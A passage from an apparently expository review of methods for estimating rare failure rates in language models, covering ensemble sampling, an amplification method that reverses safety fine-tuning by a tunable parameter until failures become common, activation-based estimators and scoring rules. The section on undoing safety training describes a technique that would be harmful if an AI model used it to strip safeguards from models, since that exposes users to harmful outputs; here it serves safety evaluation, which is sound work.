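Estimates still varied widely between runs. The best version's average was 1.29 in 100,000, with a spread of 2.00 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues rank the methods by how close their averages came to a reference rate from about a million direct samples, but those samples included only 13 failures. The reference rate's 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000 and contains the averages of both rival methods, so a relative error of 4% instead of 35% is little evidence that a method is more accurate.

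Estimates can also fall to zero when the true failure rate is much higher. On a prompt about illegal goods, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully in 0.25% of direct samples, but a rival method called Twisted SMC, which learns to steer sampling toward harmful outputs, estimated a rate of exactly zero in all five runs. Drawing the same number of samples directly would have produced two or three failures per run.

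Keeping the original model also helps when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and recalculated the rate from the outputs they already had. Methods that steer toward the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold, while estimates from weighted ensembles were off by 1% to 14%.

### Undoing safety training by degrees

A developer who has trained a failure out of a model usually still has the earlier version. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the difference between the two models' token probabilities, which shows what the training changed. A program can reverse that change by an amount set by a parameter, α. At α = −1 the program reproduces the safer model, and at α = 0 it reproduces the earlier one. As α rises above 0, it exaggerates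 the reversal until failures are common.

An unlabeled scan chooses a setting, α*, at which the failure rate seems to be still rising steadily on a logarithmic scale. The evaluator then scores one batch of 1,024 outputs there. The batch gives the failure rate at that setting, P*, and also the slope s at which its logarithm rises, because the program can calculate how the probability of each failed output changes with α. The estimate for any other setting is

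P(α) = P* × e^((α − α*) × s).

In the main example, the model should compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. At α* = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 outputs, or 12.1%. If the slope were 1.5, the safer model's rate would be 0.121 × e^(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000. With a slope of 1.7, it would be about 1 in 100,000, so an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the estimated rate by a factor of about three.

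Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rates from direct counts, which were as low as a few in 100,000. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line all the way back to the safer model. This assumption failed at least twice in longer programs, where one estimate was eight times too low and another five times too high.

The same batch also allows an importance-sampling estimate, and Reichherzer and colleagues could check how often it missed a form of failure. For one coding task, none of the safer model's failed programs appeared in the amplified batch. Two versions of importance sampling put the failure rate at 1.3% and 1.6% of the directly counted value, and the 95% intervals went no higher than 2.6%. Intervals calculated from a batch can't allow for failures that the batch doesn't contain. On another task, a single rare failure had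 so much weight that one estimate was 11 times too high.

All 41 comparisons used one model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code, and each had at least five directly counted failures. The line is untested where failures cannot be counted directly.

Reichherzer and colleagues give their results as frequencies, but a Bayesian can also account for the chance that importance sampling missed a form of failure, just as they can for the chance that deployment differs from the test. Suppose importance sampling gives a failure rate of one in 10,000, and there is a 10% chance that it missed another form of failure with a rate of one in 1,000. That chance adds another one in 10,000, which doubles the predictive probability of failure to one in 5,000.

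### Estimates from a model's internals

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, have tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a network's internal activations, without finding an input that triggers them. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The model always writes its most likely next token, and the question is how often random inputs make it choose a particular token.

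One method splits each activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. This turns 10,000 activations into 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if no real input did. The pairing assumes that the two parts vary independently. In two published comparisons over eight kinds of input, this method had average losses of 3.8 and 4.9, where lower is better. Importance sampling over inputs did better, with 2.2 to 3.3, and a constant guess did worse, with 6.5 and 6.9.

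In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust every method's outputs before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because the two parts it combines aren't independent.

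Parulekar and Liu's method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each stage keeps the tenth of the activations closest to producing the token, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. Between stages, random moves spread out the activations that were kept, guided by a fitted distribution of typical activations. Parulekar and Liu call this distribution a prior, but it describes the network's activations, not anyone's opinion about the failure rate, so the estimate can still be read as a frequency. The estimate is only as good as the distribution's fit to extreme activations, and some of the worst underestimates came from a poor fit there.

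Wu and colleagues study networks with random weights and calculate rare-event probabilities from the weights, without running any samples. Their method can outperform sampling for those networks, but trained language models don't have the same convenient mathematical structure.

### How to score such estimates

A method that returns zero can't get a finite score under the usual logarithmic measures, which is why Wu and Hilton needed the adjustment. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite. If the true rate is θ and the estimate is p, the penalty is

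∫ (t − θ)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = θ to t = p.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite at p = 0, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. (This α is different from the one in the amplification method.) An honest estimate still gets the lowest penalty. The table shows the penalties when ε is a thousandth of the true rate. They are scaled so that relative errors of the same size count about the same for common and rare failures.

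| Estimate | Penalty with α = 1.5 | Penalty with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Zero | 59 | 993 |

Which method did better depended on α. With α = 1.5, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates almost equally, the staged method beat recombination on two of three small models and tied on the third. With α = 2, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate, and underestimates were penalized more heavily. A regulator worried about a catastrophe and a developer worried about false alarms could therefore reasonably prefer different methods given the same evidence.

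The score requires the true rate, so researchers can use it to compare methods on a benchmark but not to check an estimate for a new model. For this benchmark, Wu and Hilton ran each small model on 4.3 billion random inputs. An output that occurs once in a billion inputs would appear only about four times in that sample.
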